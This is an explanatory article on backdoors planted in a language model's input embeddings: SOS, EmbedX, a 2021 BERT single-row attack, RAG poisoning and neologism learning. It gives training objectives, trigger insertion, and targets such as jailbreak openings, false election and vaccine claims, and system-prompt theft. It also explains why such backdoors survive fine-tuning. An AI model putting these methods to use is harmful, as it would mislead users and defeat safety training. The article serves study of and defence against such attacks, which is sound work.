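# Soft prompt attacks: backdoors planted in a language model's input embeddings

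## What are embeddings, soft prompts and backdoors?

A soft prompt attack hides a behaviour in a language model through its input vectors, the lists of numbers into which the model converts text before doing anything else. An attacker can train a vector to trigger a chosen response, such as a fixed false sentence or an answer to a request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker then stores the vector in the model's file or shares it as a small add-on, and the model answers as usual until its input contains the text linked to that vector. The technique comes from prompt tuning, which dates from 2021 and is a legitimate way to customise large models with little computation. It mainly concerns open models, which people download, alter and pass on, so users have to trust whoever altered the model as well as its original developer. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large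 Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) reports that one user's compressed copy of Meta's model Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads.

### From a sentence to the next word

Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of Peru is", a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer of a small open model splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. That model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and all its input and output consists of sequences of these tokens.

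A language model stores an embedding table, a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the thousands for large models. For the token "Peru", the model fetches the matching row and uses only that vector, not the word's spelling. An embedding function $f_e$ maps a token $t_i$ to a vector $e_i$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, so a sentence of $n$ tokens becomes the sequence $e_1, \dots, e_n$, or $e_{1:n}$ for short. The look-up doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so replacing a token's row changes the vector for every later use of that token.

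The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. At each layer the model computes a new vector for every position, drawing on that position and on the ones to its left. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, describe the effect of an input vector as spreading upward through the layers and rightward to later tokens, which is how the vector for "Peru" comes to affect what the model computes at "is". After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, $h_n$, by a matrix $W$ and so gets one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

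$$p(t_{n+1} \mid e_{1:n}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_n)$$

A well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Lima". The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Training needs a measure of how far these probabilities are from what the trainer wants, and the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood. For a text whose desired continuation has $m$ tokens, it is

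$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_{n+i} \mid e_{1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose the continuation is the single token "Lima". If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. Lowering the loss therefore means making the tokens of the target text more probable, given everything before them. The formula doesn't depend on whether the target is true, so the same procedure would make "Quito" likely if that were the target.

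To lower the loss, the trainer uses backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change to any number in the model's computation would affect the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning uses this information to adjust all of the model's parameters. Backpropagation also calculates this for the input vectors, so a trainer can adjust only those and leave the parameters unchanged.

### Training the prompt and freezing the model

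Before prompt tuning, people had two main ways to adapt a pretrained model to a task. They could fine-tune it, which meant storing a full copy of its parameters for each task, or they could write instructions and examples into the input. Written prompts avoided the extra copies but performed much worse. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) cites a score of 71.8 for GPT-3 with written examples on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. A fine-tuned T5, a Google model about a sixteenth the size, scored 89.3.

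Prompt tuning, their own method, keeps the model frozen and puts $p$ extra vectors in front of the $n$ embedded input tokens:

$$[P_e; X_e] \in \mathbb{R}^{(p+n) \times e}$$

Here $e$ is the length of each vector (the $d$ of the previous paragraphs), and $X_e$ holds the embedding rows looked up for the user's text. $P_e$ is the soft prompt, whose values start out random or as copies of real tokens' embeddings. Training computes the loss on each example's correct answer and backpropagates it as usual, but updates only $P_e$. A written prompt is limited to rows already in the embedding table, whereas *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey, points out that a soft prompt's vectors need not be the embeddings of real words.

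A soft prompt of five vectors for the largest T5 model contains 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector, while the model itself has 11 billion parameters. Lester and colleagues mostly used prompts of 100 vectors and trained each for 30,000 steps on one task. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE with the 11-billion-parameter model but did worse with smaller models. When they varied the prompt's length, most model sizes needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with just one. This last result is useful to an attacker because one vector fits into one row of an embedding table.

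Lester and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the tokens closest in direction to each trained vector. These tokens often formed tight clusters of similar words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the nearest words made little sense when read as a sequence. A soft prompt can therefore be close to real words without being a sentence that anyone could type.

Li and Liang's prefix tuning is closely related to prompt tuning. It builds on the observation that context can steer a model without changing its parameters. For example, putting "Barack" in front makes "Obama" much more likely. Li and Liang trained a prefix of "virtual tokens", but supplied trained values at every layer of the model, whereas prompt tuning supplies them only at the input. Prefix tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as fine-tuning and did about as well at turning data tables into text. It did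 somewhat worse at summarising news articles (35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary). Li and Liang considered vectors at the input alone less expressive, but Lester and colleagues found them sufficient once the model was large enough. An attack through the embedding table depends on input vectors being sufficient, because the table supplies vectors only to the input.

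### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. Khilar built a harmless one. Ordinary training taught a small model to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "Lima", even when the user adds that they think it is Quito. Khilar put the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changed their target answers to agree with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The resulting model still answers "Lima" without the trigger, but agrees with the user that it is Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

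The phrase is the trigger. A tester who did not know it would have about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token sequences to search, and would not know that the trigger was four tokens long. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because it would otherwise disrupt the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Khilar trained this backdoor into the model's other weights and left the embedding table frozen, which is the reverse of an attack on the table. Both count as backdoors, because the definition depends only on what the model does with and without the trigger.

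Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes as plain ratios:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{trigger-free inputs with a correct output}}{\text{all trigger-free inputs}}$$

In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. A model that agreed with every wrong suggestion, with or without the trigger, would also have a perfect attack success rate, and only its poor clean accuracy would reveal that it had no backdoor. The 0.88 is meaningful only in comparison with the same model's score without the backdoor, which is also about 0.88.

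The meaning of "success" also depends on the task, so two papers that both report 95% may have measured different things. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in their review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, that studies of text classification count only inputs that did not already belong to the attacker's target class. Studies of generated text check whether the output matches or contains a preset answer. For jailbreaks, which get a model past its safety training, *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts any response to a harmful request other than a refusal as a success.

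The usual way to keep both numbers high is to train on two sets of examples at once. Cheng and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a single minimisation over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y) + \sum_{(x^*,y_t) \in D_p} \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta), y_t) \right]$$

The first sum runs over clean data $D_c$, ordinary examples with correct outputs, and preserves the model's normal behaviour. The second runs over $D_p$, inputs $x^*$ that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's target $y_t$. Because both sums depend on the same parameters, training on the second alone could spoil the model's answers to inputs without the trigger.

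### Other attacks with similar names

NIST separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a model already in use. An adversarial input is an attack of the second kind, in which someone writes text that makes an untampered model misbehave. For example, an attacker might add an odd string of characters to a question that the model would otherwise refuse to answer. The input doesn't change the model, so the next user who writes normally gets a normal answer. If a service accepts only text, an adversarial input can only combine rows already in the embedding table.

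A backdoor is planted before the user starts using the model, but it takes effect only when its trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a word that does nothing in a clean copy of the same model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. That description fits a trigger known only to the attacker, but fits less well when the trigger is a word that ordinary users type anyway, because then the victims supply it.

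The more troublesome confusion is with the vectors used to search document databases, which engineers also call embeddings. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents related to the user's question and adds their text to the model's input. The system finds them by computing a vector for each document or passage and comparing it with a vector for the question. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes an adversary who plants malicious content in the data that such a system indexes. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), from a group that publishes lists of software security risks, gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains an instruction for the model to recommend them, written in white text on a white background.

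Database poisoning produced the attacker's answer to 97% of target questions in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), with five malicious texts per question added to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the planted text stays in place and can affect many queries and sessions, so persistence alone does not distinguish database poisoning from a backdoor. A backdoor is stored in the model's own files, whereas poisoned text is stored in a document database. The model reads that text through its normal embedding table, and deleting the document ends the attack.

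Published descriptions do not always make clear which kind of embedding an attack targets. Prompt Security's *The Embedded Threat in Your LLM* describes a database attack as one on "the embeddings layer itself" that leaves the weights unchanged, and Yang and colleagues make almost the same claim about weights for an attack on a model's token embeddings. Cheng and colleagues use "poisoning embedding" for tampering with the model. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes another variant, in which an attacker tampers with the separate model that computes the search vectors, so that a trigger word moves a text's vector towards a chosen spot. When a paper uses the phrase "embedding poisoning", it helps to check whether the vector stands for a passage in a search index or for a token at the language model's input. Soft prompt attacks concern only the input vectors,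 and they take two forms.

In an embedding-row attack, the attacker trains an adversarial embedding, which is a soft prompt vector that causes the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker then writes it over the trigger token's row in the embedding table, as Yang and colleagues did. Anyone who downloads that model file gets the backdoor, and any text containing the trigger token feeds the trained vector to the model.

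A poisoned soft prompt comes in its own file, separate from the model. Users load it in front of their own text to make a model they already have do a useful task. Its vectors also contain a backdoor, so when the text includes a trigger, the model behaves as the attacker intended, even though the model file is unchanged.

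## How is a behaviour trained into an embedding?

SOS, the embedding-row attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, is prompt tuning with different training data. The attacker pairs each training input with the answer they want the trigger to produce, rather than a correct answer.

### Training the vector

The attacker begins with attack data $D$, a small set of pairs $(x, y)$, each made up of an input $x$ and the output $y$ the attacker wants. In the simplest case, the inputs are ten ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and $y$ is always the same sentence. The attacker also creates $k$ adversarial embeddings, $e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k}$, each as long as a row of the embedding table and filled with random numbers.

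Each training step uses one pair. The tokenizer splits $x$ into $n$ tokens, the embedding table supplies their vectors $e_{1:n}$, and the training program adds the $k$ adversarial embeddings at the end. The model therefore receives $n + k$ vectors, of which only the last $k$ can change. The program splits $y$ into $m$ tokens, $t^*_{1:m}$, and computes their negative log-likelihood. The attacker wants the adversarial embeddings that make this loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

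$$\min_{e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k}} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \left[ -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\!\left(t^*_i \mid e_{1:n},\, e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k},\, t^*_{1:i-1}\right) \right]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the frozen model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $t^*_i$ of the wanted output after the input, the adversarial embeddings and the earlier wanted tokens. The symbols under "min" are the only things the attacker adjusts. After backpropagation, the program moves them a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

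$$e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k} \leftarrow e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k} - \eta \, \nabla_{e^{\text{adv}}_{1:k}} \mathcal{L}$$

Backpropagation gives the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Yang and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of this rule that adjusts the step for each number according to earlier gradients.

By default, they train with $k = 1$ on ten pairs for ten passes through the data (epochs), using a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The vector has 4,096 numbers for Llama 2 and 5,120 for Vicuna-13B, a larger chat model. At one update per pair, training takes 100 updates, compared with the 30,000 steps that Lester and colleagues used. An attacker can use far fewer updates partly because the goal may be much simpler than a real task. To produce one fixed sentence, the model doesn't have to get anything right about the input.

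A larger $k$ gives the attacker more numbers to adjust, but each extra vector needs its own trigger token, which makes the trigger longer. On Vicuna-7B, one vector was enough for every attack Yang and colleagues tried, and adding more didn't help. Llama 2 was harder to jailbreak. One vector worked on 60 of 100 harmful requests, two on 65, three on 68 and five on 88. With only 100 test requests, the differences between the first three results could easily be chance, but the rise to 88 is too large to dismiss as chance. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed throughout, so longer training might have improved these figures.

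### A worked example

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows what the training does. Suppose the model's score for the target output, $s$, is just the sum of the first coordinates of its input vectors. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The input has two ordinary tokens that each contribute $-1$ to the score, followed by a trainable vector whose first coordinate, $v$, starts at 0. The score is $-2$, the probability $p$ of the target output is 0.119, and the loss, $-\log p$, is 2.13.

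For this model the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is $-(1 - p)$, which is $-0.881$ at the start. It is negative, so raising $v$ lowers the loss. One gradient step of size 1 moves $v$ from 0 to 0.881, which raises the score to $-1.119$ and the probability to 0.246. Later steps are smaller because the gradient shrinks as the probability rises, and $v$ takes about two dozen steps to reach 5.

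| Value of $v$ | Score with the trigger | Probability with the trigger | Loss | Probability without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.13 | 0.119 |
| 0.881 | −1.119 | 0.246 | 1.40 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.119 |

The last column never changes because, without the trigger, the input contains only the two ordinary tokens, and the score is $-2$ whatever the value of $v$. The other coordinates of the trainable vector don't change either, since they don't affect the score and their gradient is therefore zero.

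In a transformer, the effect of one vector depends on the vectors around it, whereas the trigger in this linear example adds the same amount to the score of every input. That dependence is why a single adversarial embedding can produce a different answer to each question. Training is also less predictable in a transformer. A bigger step always helps in the example, because the loss keeps falling as $v$ grows, but in a real model a step can be too big. When Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 for the jailbreak on Vicuna-7B, the loss stayed at 0.75 after ten epochs instead of falling to 0.06, and the number of successful jailbreaks dropped from 96 in 100 to 6. They attribute this to overshooting, where each step jumps past the values that would have worked.

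### Writing the vector into the embedding table

Training produces an adversarial embedding, which is a list of numbers. A chatbot user can't type it in, because the model looks up the embedding of every typed token in its embedding table. The attacker could try typing the real token whose embedding is closest to the trained one instead.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained a vector to keep reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, from ever reaching an answer. When they replaced the vector with its nearest neighbour in the table, the loss usually returned to its level before training, because even the closest real token was too far away for the attack to work. Adding random noise or repeatedly moving the vector to a real token during training did not fully solve the problem. They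 therefore wrote the vector into the table as the embedding of a chosen trigger, as Yang and colleagues do.

For SOS, this last step is an assignment for each of the $k$ trigger tokens:

$$f_e(t^{\text{adv}}_i) \leftarrow e^{\text{adv}}_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k$$

From then on, the embedding function $f_e$ returns the adversarial embedding for the trigger token $t^{\text{adv}}_i$.

The attacker can choose the trigger after training because the training objective doesn't include it. During training, the adversarial embedding enters the model directly, without a look-up, so the trigger's old embedding and spelling have no effect. Whichever token the attacker picks afterwards, the look-up supplies the same numbers and the model performs the same calculation. To check this, Yang and colleagues moved trained vectors from their default trigger, "é" with a space before it, to the token "Sdk" and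 got identical results.

"Sdk" and "é" were already in the vocabulary. Reusing an existing token leaves the tokenizer and the size of the embedding table unchanged, but the token's original embedding is lost, and anyone who uses the token for its normal purpose sets off the backdoor. The backdoor is tied to the token for a space followed by "é", not to the letter itself, so a word like "café" should be safe as long as the tokenizer doesn't produce that token.

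Adding a new token as the trigger takes more work. The string "Thx! :D" was not in the vocabulary, so the original tokenizer would split it into several pieces. Yang and colleagues first had to add it to the tokenizer as a single token, then give it its own row in the embedding table. This keeps every old embedding intact and lets an attacker use a whole phrase or sentence as one trigger token. However, the attack then depends on both the altered tokenizer and the altered embedding table. If a user loads the model with the original tokenizer, it splits "Thx! :D" into the usual pieces and the model never looks up the new row.

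A new token can also have a row in the output matrix $W$, which scores the possible next tokens. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a method that trains both the input row and the output row. A backdoor needs only the input row, because the model never has to generate the trigger.

Researchers also use this technique openly, to give people better control over a model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes teaching a model new words by adding a token for each word and training only its embedding. The model's output doesn't change when a prompt doesn't contain the new word. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) note that learning one such word means training only $d$ parameters.

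Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They put each new word into a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" and trained its embedding on 2,100 examples. Separate words stood for short answers, flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers. The word for wrong answers made the model's answers about as wrong, on average, as the training examples. A word for long answers closed only 36% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples.

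Hewitt and colleagues trained their embeddings somewhat differently from SOS. They started each embedding as a copy of a neutral word's embedding instead of random numbers, and they got better results from a loss that compares a wanted answer with an unwanted one than from the plain negative log-likelihood. Their experiments are still good evidence for the mechanism behind SOS, because a different group ran them on a different model. The new word for wrong answers would be a backdoor if someone hid it in a model and gave that model to people who didn't know the word was there.

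### How the wanted output defines the attack

Yang and colleagues used the same training procedure for several attacks, changing little except the pairs in $D$. To make the model always produce the same sentence, they paired ten unrelated instructions with that sentence, such as a false claim that coronavirus vaccines caused monkeypox. The target output is the same for every instruction, so the vector only has to make the model ignore the instruction.

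To change the model's style, Yang and colleagues needed a different output for each input. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite ordinary answers to sound like a stage pirate. Each question kept its own answer, so the vector had to change the wording while the content still followed from the question. They used the same approach for disinformation, with GPT-3.5 writing answers to questions about the 2020 US presidential election that included the false claim that Donald Trump had won. After training on ten of these question-answer pairs, the model could produce otherwise normal answers that included the claim, though they say it didn't always succeed.

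For a jailbreak, the attacker trains the model to produce only the opening of an answer. Each harmful request is paired with a sentence that agrees to it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The attacker doesn't have to write the harmful content, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Yang and colleagues took this target from GCG, an earlier attack that searches for a string of real tokens to add to the request. GCG minimises the same loss without changing the model file, but it can use only embeddings that are already in the table. SOS can set an embedding's numbers freely, and Yang and colleagues say this is why it succeeded more often.

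The last attack steals the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user's first message and often wants to keep secret. During training, $x$ takes the place of the system prompt, the adversarial embedding takes the place of the user's message, and the target output $y$ is $x$ itself. Copying is therefore the only thing the training pairs have in common.

The number of pairs an attack needs seems to depend on how much the vector has to learn. With a vector trained on a single pair, Vicuna-7B answered 91 of 100 test questions in pirate style. Prompt stealing did badly with three pairs or fewer and worked well with ten. This is probably because a vector trained on one or two prompts can lower the loss by making those texts more probable, whereas with ten different prompts it is easier to learn to copy whatever prompt is present.

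Yang and colleagues used the same procedure for protection, training a "copyright token" that website owners could put around their text to stop a model from using it in an answer. Each training input contained a question and two passages, one marked with the token, and the target output was the answer from the unmarked passage. They put the token on both sides of the protected passage because putting it only at the end gave unreliable results. An adversarial embedding's position can therefore matter as well as its values.

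An attacker doesn't need a complete wanted output at all. Zhang and colleagues wanted their reasoning models to keep doubting themselves, so they trained the vector to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely at the end of each step of reasoning. They placed the adversarial embedding in front of a maths problem $P$ and its worked answer $a$, and maximised the average probability of those words:

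$$\max_{e^{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(P,a)} \left[ \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} p_\theta\!\left(t \mid e^{\text{adv}},\, P,\, a_{1:j}\right) \right]$$

$S$ is the set of positions in the answer where a punctuation mark ends a step, $T$ is the set of hesitant words, and $a_{1:j}$ is the answer up to position $j$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, which were 20 hard maths problems with answers sampled from an existing reasoning model. The formula does not specify how the text should continue after "Wait", so the model generates the continuation itself. At the end of the next step, the vector again makes the model likely to hesitate.

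### Publication and later versions

SOS appears to still be a preprint, so its results have probably not been peer-reviewed. The lead author, Ziqing Yang, lists it only as a 2024 preprint. The German research centre CISPA does not include it in its list of Yang's conference and journal papers, which runs to 2026.

A related embedding-based backdoor, *EmbedX*, did pass peer review. Yan, Li and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), EmbedX also begins by training a vector that causes the wanted behaviour. It then adjusts the embeddings of real tokens to align with that vector, whereas SOS copies the vector straight into the trigger's row.

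## Is it true that no weights change and no clean data is needed?

Yang, Backes and colleagues present SOS as an attack that needs no clean data and leaves the model's weights unmodified. The attack does modify weights in the usual sense of the word, because it overwrites a row of the embedding table, which is part of the weights. It needs no clean data if the model uses the table only to read its input and the trigger doesn't appear in ordinary text. The idea of planting a backdoor in a single row comes from an earlier attack on text classifiers, from 2021. That work also tested what an attacker can do without examples of the classifier's task.

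### One row of a stored table

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and the model file stores. The embedding table fits that description as well as any matrix in the transformer layers. Yang, Backes and colleagues are open about the change and write that the weights stay as they were, "with only the embeddings of a single token being modified". By "weights" they evidently mean the parameters outside the table. The authors of the earlier attack, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, count the row among the model's parameters and claim only to change far fewer of them than other attacks do. (The two lead authors, Ziqing Yang and Wenkai Yang, are different people.)

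For a model with 7 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the altered share is

$$\frac{4{,}096}{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 0.00006%. At two bytes per number, the attacker changes 8,192 bytes of a 14-gigabyte file. The other rows of the table and all the transformer layers stay exactly the same.

Even a change this small gives the file a different checksum, a short code calculated from every byte of the file. Someone who downloads what should be an exact copy of the developer's model can therefore detect the change by comparing checksums. This doesn't work for a fine-tuned or quantised copy (one compressed by rounding its parameters), because fine-tuning and quantising change the checksum too. Quantising also rounds most of the model's other parameters, so "everything else" in a poisoned quantised copy is unchanged only relative to a clean copy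 quantised in the same way.

### Why the attacker can leave out clean data

For a classifier $f$ with original parameters $\theta$ and altered parameters $\theta'$, Yang, Li and colleagues write the usual backdoor trade-off as

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y \neq y_T}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat f(x \oplus \tau;\theta') \neq y_T\}\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big(f(x;\theta'),\, f(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

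Here $x \oplus \tau$ is the text $x$ with the trigger $\tau$ inserted, $\hat f$ is the class the model predicts, and $y_T$ is the class the attacker wants. The attack term is the share of triggered texts on which the attack fails, counting only texts that don't already belong to the target class. The clean term measures how much the altered model's outputs differ from the original's on ordinary texts $D$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

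An attacker who retrains the whole model needs examples from $D$ to keep the clean term small, but an embedding-row attacker doesn't. Split the parameters into the trigger's row $r_\tau$, the other rows $R$, and everything after the table, $W$. When a classifier reads a text without the trigger, it looks up only rows in $R$ and passes them through $W$. The row $r_\tau$ takes no part in the calculation, so for any replacement $r'_\tau$,

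$$f(x;\, r'_\tau, R, W) = f(x;\, r_\tau, R, W) \quad \text{whenever } \tau \notin x.$$

The clean term compares two identical outputs, so it is zero for any $\lambda$. Only the attack term remains, and the attacker can minimise it without clean examples. Some versions of the objective compare the model's answers with correct labels instead of with its earlier outputs. The clean term is then a constant rather than zero, but this doesn't affect which row is best.

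This is a stronger guarantee than good accuracy on clean inputs, since every output probability stays the same. It also explains why the models poisoned with SOS scored exactly the same on benchmarks as the originals.

### The 2021 attack on BERT

Yang, Li and colleagues worked with BERT, an older Google language model that they fine-tuned to sort texts into classes. They begin with what they call the Data-Free Attacking Theorem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all sequences of words, including nonsense, and let $D$ be the real texts that users will give the model. If the backdoored model $f^*$ assigns the target class to every sequence in $\mathcal{S}$ once the trigger is inserted, it does the same for every text in $D$:

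$$\big[\,f^*(x \oplus \tau) = y_T \;\; \forall x \in \mathcal{S}\,\big] \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,f^*(z \oplus \tau) = y_T \;\; \forall z \in D\,\big]$$

The proof is that $D$ is a subset of $\mathcal{S}$, and whatever holds for every member of a set holds for every member of its subsets. The theorem doesn't show that a suitable row exists or that training would find one. Yang, Li and colleagues considered $\mathcal{S}$ too large to cover with a representative sample, so they trained on passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested the result on film reviews, product reviews and questions. The evidence that a row trained on one kind of text works on another therefore comes from their experiments.

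Their algorithm first finds the trigger's row $w$ and records its original length, or norm, $\lVert w_0 \rVert$. At each step, it takes a batch of texts, inserts the trigger at random positions and computes the loss for the target class. It then makes two changes to the row:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w \mathcal{L}, \qquad\quad w \leftarrow w \cdot \frac{\lVert w_0 \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

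The gradient step, with learning rate $\alpha$, is the same kind of update that SOS uses. The rescaling then restores the row's original norm, so training can change the vector's direction but not its length. This is meant to make the altered row less conspicuous. Because the norm comes from the trigger token's old embedding, the attacker has to choose the trigger before training, unlike in SOS.

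The triggers were the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", one for each task, inserted about once per 100 words. The version without task data used 20,000 fake samples, each a WikiText passage with the trigger inserted and the target class as its label. The passages were 300 words long for sentiment tasks and 100 for tasks that compare two sentences. The baseline was BadNet, which retrains the whole model on poisoned examples.

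The table gives the results when neither method had any data from the task. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, while IMDb and Amazon contain full reviews. QNLI tests whether the model can judge if a sentence answers a question, and QQP tests whether it can judge if two questions mean the same thing. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | One row: attack success | One row: clean accuracy | Full retraining: attack success | Full retraining: clean accuracy |
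|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 100.00 | 92.55 | 81.54 | 62.39 |
| IMDb | 93.58 | 98.61 | 93.57 | 98.90 | 50.08 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 99.94 | 97.00 | 21.98 | 89.25 |
| QNLI | 91.56 | 100.00 | 91.56 | 99.98 | 52.70 |
| QQP | 91.41 | 100.00 | 91.38 | 99.99 | 43.23 |

Full retraining left the model with a clean accuracy of 50.08% on IMDb, no better than guessing, so it was probably giving nearly every review the target label. Full retraining also seriously damaged the model's normal performance on QNLI and QQP. Changing one embedding row kept clean accuracy within 0.03 percentage points of the original on all five tasks.

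The clean term should be exactly zero, but there were tiny losses on IMDb, Amazon and QQP. The most likely reason is that a few ordinary test texts contained the trigger. Strings such as "mb" and "cf" do appear in real writing, and a loss of 0.03 points on Amazon's 400,000 test reviews is a net loss of about 120 correct answers. The loss on each task was also the same whichever data was used to train the row, as we would expect if the same few texts caused it.

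The advantage is smaller when the attacker has the real task data. In that case, both methods succeeded on at least 99% of triggered inputs for all five tasks, and full retraining lowered clean accuracy by 0.61 to 5.02 points. Yang, Li and colleagues also put five triggers, one per class, into a single model that sorts reviews into five classes. Each trigger worked almost every time, and accuracy stayed at 54.59%. Full retraining reduced it to 53.57% with task data and 51.45% without.

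The single-row attack did worst when trained on SST-2 sentences and tested on Amazon reviews, where it succeeded on only 73.11% of triggered reviews, compared with 98.50% for full retraining. The paper attributes this to length, since SST-2 training texts average 10 words and Amazon reviews about 79. A separate experiment supports this explanation. With fake samples shorter than 50 words, the attack did well on SST-2 but poorly on IMDb and Amazon, while with samples of more than 200 words it succeeded over 90% of the time on both IMDb and Amazon. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a row trained on SST-2 sentences reached 95.86% on IMDb, where reviews average about 230 words. In this case, having related data was worse than having none, because an attacker without it can cut WikiText passages to any length.

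### Why fine-tuning leaves a rare row alone

People who download a model often fine-tune it on their own data, which could erase a backdoor. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this by poisoning a model and then fine-tuning it for three epochs on clean examples. When they trained the embedding row on SST-2 and fine-tuned the model on IMDb, the trigger still worked on 98.33% of reviews, against 34.60% for BadNet. RIPPLES, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, reached 98.21%, but its clean accuracy was 88.59%, compared with 93.70% for the embedding attack. In the other three combinations of SST-2 and IMDb, BadNet's backdoor still worked at least 94% of the time, so a backdoor planted by full retraining can also survive fine-tuning.

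The single row lasts because fine-tuning has almost no way to change it. The model uses the row $E_r$ only where token $r$ appears in the input, so backpropagation adds up gradients from those positions alone:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_r} = \sum_{j:\,x_j = r} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_j}$$

If the token never appears in the fine-tuning data, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is zero. If it appears in a few examples, its embedding row gets only a few updates, while the rest of the model gets thousands.

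A row without gradients can still shrink. Many training programs use weight decay, which makes parameters slightly smaller at every step to keep them from growing too large. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the length of an unused row after $T$ steps, with learning rate $\eta_t$ and decay strength $\lambda$ (a different $\lambda$ from the one in the backdoor objective):

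$$\lVert E_r^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert E_r^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

Over a full pretraining run, embedding rows can shrink to almost nothing. This happened to 251 rows in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, and nearly all of them shrank to a length of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. None of the 251 corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text.

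Fine-tuning is far too short for weight decay to shrink unused rows to near zero. Three epochs on IMDb's 23,000 training reviews, in batches of 32, come to about 2,160 steps. With a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a decay strength of 0.1, an unused row would lose about 0.4% of its length and keep its direction. Liu and colleagues also observe that fine-tuned models inherit these near-zero rows from their starting models, which is further evidence that fine-tuning barely changes unused rows.

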